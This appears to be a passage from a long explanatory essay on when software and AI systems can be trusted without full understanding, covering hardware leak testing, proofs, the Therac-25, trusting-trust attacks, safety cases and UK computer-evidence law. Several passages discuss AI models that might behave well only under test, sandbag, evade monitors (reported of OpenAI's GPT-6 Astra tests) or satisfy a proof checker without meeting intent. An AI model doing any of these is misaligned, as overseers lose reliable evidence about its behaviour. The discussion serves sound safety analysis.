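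Programmers can then reason about leaks without knowing the circuits. Under the first contract, dividing a secret by 7 is safe because the only observation is the divisor, which is always 7, but dividing by a secret is unsafe. If secrets never affect a program's observations and the processor satisfies the contract, an attacker learns nothing about the secrets from the hardware signals that the contract covers.

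Cryptographers had long relied on an unwritten contract under which a program reveals only the path it takes and the addresses it uses. Guarnieri and colleagues showed that processors with speculative execution break this contract. These processors satisfy a weaker one, under which a program also reveals the addresses it uses on wrongly predicted paths, so programmers have to check those paths as well. With the hardware defences the researchers studied, a bounds check is enough to confine an untrusted program, but cryptographic code still needs further protection.

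Those proofs concern a simplified processor. Reineke reports that researchers have verified contracts for real processors only when the designs are fairly simple and public. Commercial designs are probably too complex for even the manufacturers' own engineers to verify with current methods. Intel and ARM have begun to promise that certain instructions take the same time for all data when a special mode is on, but the promise does not rule out timing differences caused by speculation.

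Researchers can still test a closed chip against a contract. A tool called Revizor generates random programs and inputs, runs them on the chip, and records which parts of the cache they disturb. It also runs them in a model of the contract, which predicts the permitted leaks. If the model predicts the same leaks for two inputs but they disturb different parts of the chip's cache, the chip has leaked something the contract doesn't permit.

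In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended Revizor to test the barriers between virtual machines, and between the kernel and ordinary programs. Their tests ran for 88 machine-days on three Intel and three AMD processors and found four new leaks, with only two false alarms. One leak exposed data from one virtual machine to another, which matters to anyone who rents part of a shared server.

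Tests like these can find violations of a contract but can't prove that a chip satisfies it. The 3/n bound helps little here, because an attacker won't choose programs the way a random generator does. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the approach to designs before manufacture, when engineers can still change the circuits.

Other researchers derive a contract by testing the chip. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026) describes a tool that proposes a contract for a closed processor and uses Revizor or a similar program to search for violations. A contract found this way can miss leaks that the tests did not trigger.

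### Proving that a program doesn't leak

*Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) presents an extended version of Spectector, a tool that searches programs for speculative leaks or proves that they have none. A program passes if its speculative execution reveals no more than its ordinary execution.

In the two-line Spectre example, an ordinary run with x out of range reads neither array, but if the processor wrongly predicts that x is in range, it reads `array2` at a position that depends on the secret. Spectector represents the unknown memory contents with symbols and uses a solver to check whether two memories can agree on all public data and produce the same observable behavior in the ordinary run, but different behavior in the speculative one. Two such memories exist in this example, so Spectector reports a leak.

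The compiler Clang can protect this program by adding instructions that force the read of `array2` to a fixed address when x is out of range. Spectector then finds that every possible memory produces the same reads, which proves that the protected version is secure. It can do this without a model of how the processor makes its predictions. It treats every prediction as wrong, and the researchers proved that this worst case covers any predictor, as long as the processor speculates for no more than a set number of steps.

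Fabian and colleagues tested 291 small programs, compiled from 41 examples with and without protection. When Clang and Intel's compiler inserted instructions that stop speculation, Spectector proved every result secure. Microsoft's compiler inserted them more selectively, and Spectector found leaks in 16 of the 30 programs protected by the newer of the two versions tested. These were old compiler versions, so the count is a poor guide to current ones, but it shows that switching a protection on is weak evidence that it works.

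The proof still depends on a list of the ways processors speculate. Some leaks appear only when two kinds of speculation combine, such as when a processor wrongly guesses both a branch and the address a write will use. The new version of Spectector lets researchers describe each kind separately and then combine them. In one program, Intel's compiler added a barrier that is unnecessary under Spectector's model, but Fabian and colleagues note that it might be needed on a processor that speculates in a way the model leaves out. Spectector also handles only part of the x86 instruction set, and the examples are tiny, so a similar result for a whole browser is a long way off.

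### Proofs about learned models

Verifying a neural network usually means proving that its output has some property for every input in a given set. For example, a proof might show that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from a certain photograph by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel. The proof covers all of these pictures, which are too many to test one by one.

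A tiny network shows how this works. Its input x can be any number from 0.4 to 0.9, and it has two units that output 0 whenever their result would be negative:

A = max(0, 2x)

B = max(0, 2x − 1)

The output is A − B, and the task is to prove that it is always at least 0.5. A quick method calculates a range for each unit. A lies between 0.8 and 1.8, and B between 0 and 0.8, so A − B is at least 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. That bound is true but too weak, because A and B can't both be 0.8 for the same input.

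A more exact method splits the problem at x = 0.5, where B switches on. Below 0.5, B is 0 and the output is 2x, which is at least 0.8. From 0.5 upwards, the output is 2x − (2x − 1), which is 1. The property therefore holds for every x in the range.

Each unit that can switch on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could require up to 2^300. Verification tools combine the two methods, computing quick ranges where those suffice and splitting into cases only where they must. They can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, mostly for very small changes to a picture. Qwen3-235B, the model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has 235 billion parameters, and that size, rather than Rice's theorem, is the obstacle to verifying it.

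Even a successful proof may establish less than it seems to. If a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat", a proof that small changes don't affect the label only guarantees that the network will mislabel slightly altered versions too. The inputs covered by the proof also leave out much that happens in practice, such as fog or a tilted camera. And a proof that treats numbers as exact may not hold for the software that runs the network, because that software rounds numbers and may round them differently when the batch size changes.

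Even a larger network that labels every test picture correctly would lack a full specification to be proved against, because nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a dog. If someone could, there would be little reason to train a network. Nor can anyone write a formula for whether a language model is helpful and does no harm. Developers can prove something about a network when its inputs have a clear meaning, for example that a higher income never lowers a credit score if everything else stays the same. They could also let a second model judge whether the first behaves as intended, but then they would have to trust the second model.

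### When an AI writes the proof

Proofs about ordinary programs face a different obstacle, which is that they take people a lot of work to write. By 2025 and 2026, language models could write many of them, in languages that let a program check each step. This is a good use for a system that nobody fully understands, because the result of the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for most of seL4's proofs, is designed so that users have to trust only a small part of it, and a separate program can recheck its proofs.

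Machine-written proofs could also improve the plan of having an AI rebuild software from its specification and tests, because a proof covers inputs that no test tried. But somebody still has to judge whether the theorem matches what the users need. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page about seL4, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

If someone asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets the specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules out that program. The specification still leaves open how long the program takes and the order in which it returns two customers with the same name, and by Hyrum's law some users will come to depend on both.

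Human programmers make such mistakes in specifications too, but often compensate for them without noticing. IronFleet's developers wrote code that recognised repeated requests although their specification didn't require it, presumably because they knew what such a server is for. An AI that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work has less reason to include anything the theorem doesn't require. It may also run into flaws in the checking tools, like those Fonseca and colleagues found, more often than a person who submits one proof at a time.

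If the AI also writes the specification, someone still has to judge whether it is right, although reading a specification is usually less work than reading the program. Reviewers can also test the specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a verified program, for example by deleting statements or changing conditions, and then runs the verification again. If the program still passes, either the damaged code was unnecessary or the specification has a gap. seL4's developers also test their verified code. They know that the kernel follows its specification, but they want to find out whether the specification describes the kernel they intended.

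## When is it reasonable to trust a system without understanding it?

seL4's developers know their kernel thoroughly and still test it. Most people who depend on software know far less about it and have to decide whether to believe its results anyway. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a general answer called process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works. Goldman compared it to an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

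### Grounds for thinking a process reliable

Durán and Formanek adapt this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They find Goldman's version too lenient because it doesn't require anyone to have reasons to think the process is reliable. In their version, researchers may believe the results of a simulation they can't follow if they can give such reasons, and if those reasons come from reliable methods. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from a random distribution of households. If the random number generator is faulty, researchers can't trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. Durán and Formanek admit that they don't know where this chain of reasons ends.

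They describe four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the equations describe the world well enough for the intended use. Suppose a program calculates that a dropped ball falls 19.6 metres in two seconds. This agrees with the formula for a fall without air resistance, so the program passes verification. A real beach ball falls less far, so the program fails validation for beach balls, though it may pass for steel ones.

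The second source is robustness, or agreement between models built in different ways. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with two programs. One represented individual people, and the other local populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of people infected was 5% to 10% larger in the second, which assumed that people within a group mix evenly. This agreement is a reason to trust the timing. But both programs started from the same initial conditions, and a mistake in those could have skewed both results.

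The third source is a history of successes and failures. Developers who need to connect several computers can use lessons from earlier projects that arranged them in a ring or a star. The fourth is expert knowledge. Ajelli's group knew the assumptions behind both programs well enough to expect a difference of about 5% to 10%, so it didn't alarm them.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation strong grounds for trusting a system, and expert knowledge alone rather weak, but they offer no way to measure how strong either is. The balance between them also depends on the field. They note that scarce data make validation difficult in climate science, so researchers there rely more on experts.

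How reliable a system has to be depends on whether people check its results. *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (Hinsen, 2023) gives the example of AlphaFold, a learned model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions can be wrong, but they are very useful to biologists who test them in experiments. Software built into a scientific instrument has to be much more reliable, because researchers use its output without checking it.

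Hinsen also points out that almost no scientific software gets a thorough independent review. Medium-sized specialist tools are the hardest to review because they are too big for one person to examine in a single session and usually have too few users to justify an expensive audit. If everyone in a field uses the same package, nobody is left to criticise it from outside. Many researchers who say a program is well tested may therefore know only that many others use it.

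### The Therac-25

A long history of use misled the makers of the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs how the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Several of them died.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block a dangerous setting whatever the software does. The manufacturer, AECL, left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it reused from earlier machines.

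One fault appeared when an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. When it did, some parts of the machine were set for X-rays and others for electrons. This happened to two patients at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, within a month in 1986. In the first case, the screen showed a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator continued the treatment.

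The Therac-20's software had the same fault. At a centre in Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using the machine, then stopped blowing for months. The students entered and edited the settings in unusual ways. The interlocks stopped the beam each time, so the software fault had looked like a minor electrical nuisance.

AECL left remaining software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, arguing that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. But the older machines had achieved their good record with both software and interlocks, so that record did not show what the software would do alone. Anthropic's engineers made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when they removed a workaround that had been hiding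 a compiler bug.

A record can also look good because the conditions that trigger a fault have not yet occurred. The Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software from Ariane 4, including a routine that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4's flights. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch.

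The 3/n bound from the previous section does not apply to such cases, because it holds only if future inputs resemble those already tried. Before relying on an old record, one should ask whether the new inputs stay within the old range, whether anyone would have noticed earlier failures, and what kept those failures from causing harm. AECL could have answered the last question by finding out how often the Therac-20's interlocks had acted, and why.

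### Behaviour that appears in no source code

The Therac-25's faults were in its source code, where a careful reader could in principle have found them. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading the source is not always enough.

A compiler is itself a program, and its developers often compile each new version with the previous one. An attacker could change a compiler so that it adds a hidden behaviour to another program, such as accepting an extra password at login. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could find this change. But the attacker could also make the compiler recognise its own source code and add the same changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker could then remove the changes from the source, and each new compiler would still inherit them from the one before.

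Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves, and he noted that the trick also works below the compiler, including in a processor's internal control code. Taken literally, his conclusion would rule out trusting nearly all software, since hardly anyone makes their own compiler and processor. He showed that such an attack is possible and that reading source code can't rule it out, but not that it is common. Attackers have used simpler versions. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders in the company's build system swapped in an altered source file just as the system compiled the product, so official updates contained a back door.

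David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack. It requires the source code of the suspect compiler, A, and a second, unrelated compiler, B.

1. Use B to compile A's source code. The result, A1, is a different file from A, because B translates code differently, but it should behave as A's source code specifies.
2. Use A1 to compile A's source code again. Call the result A2.
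3. Compare A2 with the original A, which was made by compiling the same source code with A itself.

If A does only what its source code specifies, A and A1 behave alike. They therefore compile the same source code into the same file, and A2 matches A exactly. If A adds something hidden that B does not, A2 will lack it and the files will differ. The test requires a compiler that gives identical output each time, since even a stored date would cause a mismatch. Wheeler applied it to gcc in his 2009 dissertation, using Intel's compiler as B.

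Compiler B may have bugs, or even a hidden behaviour of its own, as long as these don't reproduce A's. This assumption is easier to believe than the one fault-tolerant software needs, which is that separately written versions fail independently. Separate teams of programmers often make the same mistakes, but they are unlikely to put the same secret change into two unrelated compilers by accident.

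Reproducible builds apply a related check to ordinary programs. The developers remove anything that varies from one compilation to the next, such as dates and file locations, so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. If several people working independently compile the source code and get the same file that the developers distribute, an intruder in the developers' build system probably did not alter it. But if they all used the same corrupted compiler, they would get the same bad file, so Wheeler's test is still useful. Neither check shows that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

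A learned model has no such text to read. Someone could repeat the training exactly to confirm that the parameters came from the stated data and program, but neither the data nor the program describes how the model will behave.

### Is good behaviour enough?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to understand the inner workings of very powerful models before the world relies on them. He thought such systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work." His main worry was that training could produce a model that deceives people. Testing such a model by its behaviour, he wrote, is a bit like asking somebody whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

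Amodei asked for something like a brain scan of a model rather than complete understanding of it. The scan would be very likely to find many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He opposed making such scans compulsory yet, because nobody could say what a law should require. Amodei is not a neutral observer, because he also hoped interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

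People rely on many things without understanding how they work. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how they work. Trials, careful monitoring and long experience justify their use. Computational reliabilism allows people to trust software on similar grounds. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly argue that people with good character and well-trained judgement can use opaque AI systems responsibly if they know a necessary minimum about what the systems do.

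Wood and Rebera's examples are mostly military. In one, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a human checks the video, sees no weapon and prevents any harm. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon, people might be unable to stop the attack. They acknowledge that even a human supervisor may be too slow to intervene, or too ready to trust the machine. A supervisor also needs accurate information, and the operator in Tyler had only a screen that showed too small a dose.

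The comparison with anaesthetics fails for deception, the problem that worries Amodei most. A drug does not act differently because it is in a trial, but a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Passing a million tests that it recognised would then be no evidence against deception, since a deceptive model would pass them too. Behavioural evidence is much stronger for a model that labels photographs, or one whose answers people check before using them.

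Like any other method, an interpretability method gives reason to trust a model only if there are good grounds to think the method itself works, and some have found patterns even in random networks. Success at finding planted faults is also a track record, and it may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. For now, it is sensible to treat interpretability results as additional evidence, which matters most where a system could recognise when it is being tested and its failures would be hard to reverse.

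### Safety cases

Developers can set out all this evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

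A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model, when offered as a customer-service assistant, will not help anyone carry out a major cyberattack." The developers divide this into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and explain why the smaller claims together support the main one. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step. A list of test results does not allow this, because it leaves out why the developers think the tests are enough.

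*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument that developers could make about advanced AI. They might argue that a model is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. Each argument needs different evidence. Capability tests can support the first claim if the model performs as well as it can on them, and monitoring can support the second if the model can't evade it.

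OpenAI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra cast doubt on both conditions, since the model could underperform unnoticed and sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI proposed that auditors use methods beyond the chain of thought. In a safety case, these methods would add evidence that does not depend on what the model writes.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore did not look hard for the hazard that destroyed it. Reviewers independent of the developer, whose job is to find the weakest step in the argument, make this less likely.

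### When the law assumes that computers work

Courts in England and Wales do not normally ask for anything like a safety case before they accept a computer's output as evidence, although they once had a stricter rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that, under section 69 of a 1984 Act, a statement in a computer document was admissible only if somebody showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate.

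The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69. Since 2000, courts have instead presumed that a computer was operating correctly. A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the software may have been faulty, and the party relying on the computer must then prove that it was working.

The Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran it. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs that branch staff could not see, but did not tell the people it prosecuted. It had also argued for the change in the law when the Law Commission consulted on it.

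These defendants could not show what had caused the shortfall. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the side without access to the system had to explain how it was unreliable. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had not been reliable, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the remaining convictions.

A system that is usually right can still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches use an accounting program. In one year, staff steal from 50 branches, and the program detects every theft but also wrongly reports missing money at 50 others. It is right about 99.5% of branches, but 100 branches show a shortfall, and half of those shortfalls are the program's errors. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a prosecutor picks out the rare cases in which a computer reports that something is wrong.

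It is less clear how far the presumption itself caused the convictions. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) reports that prosecutors apparently did not invoke it in the Horizon cases. They may not have needed to, since a presumption spares them from raising the matter. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry also warned that new rules of evidence would not stop a prosecutor from deliberately withholding what it knows. The old rule, section 69, was not a complete safeguard either. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) quotes Lord Beamish on a postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. She learned only in 2026 that her conviction had been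 overturned.

The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, but to exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It was concerned about the effect on common prosecutions such as driving offences. The boundary is hard to defend technically, because a breathalyser also uses software to calculate its result.

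Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the ministry, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated for AI systems whose outputs are probabilistic. Such a system can be wrong even when it is operating properly. If a face recognition program wrongly matches one pair of photographs in 10,000, and the police compare a suspect's picture with 50,000 others, they should expect about five false matches without any malfunction. A court would need to know the error rate and how many comparisons the police made.

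Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law in 2026. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 but then withdrew the amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a milder scheme, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, supported her. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and remarked that criminal justice there had not ground to a halt.

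Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, after the minister indicated that she preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The bill became law on 8 May 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026). The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, had an item on its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) about rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. Such rules could make it easier to challenge a computer's output, but they would leave the presumption in place.
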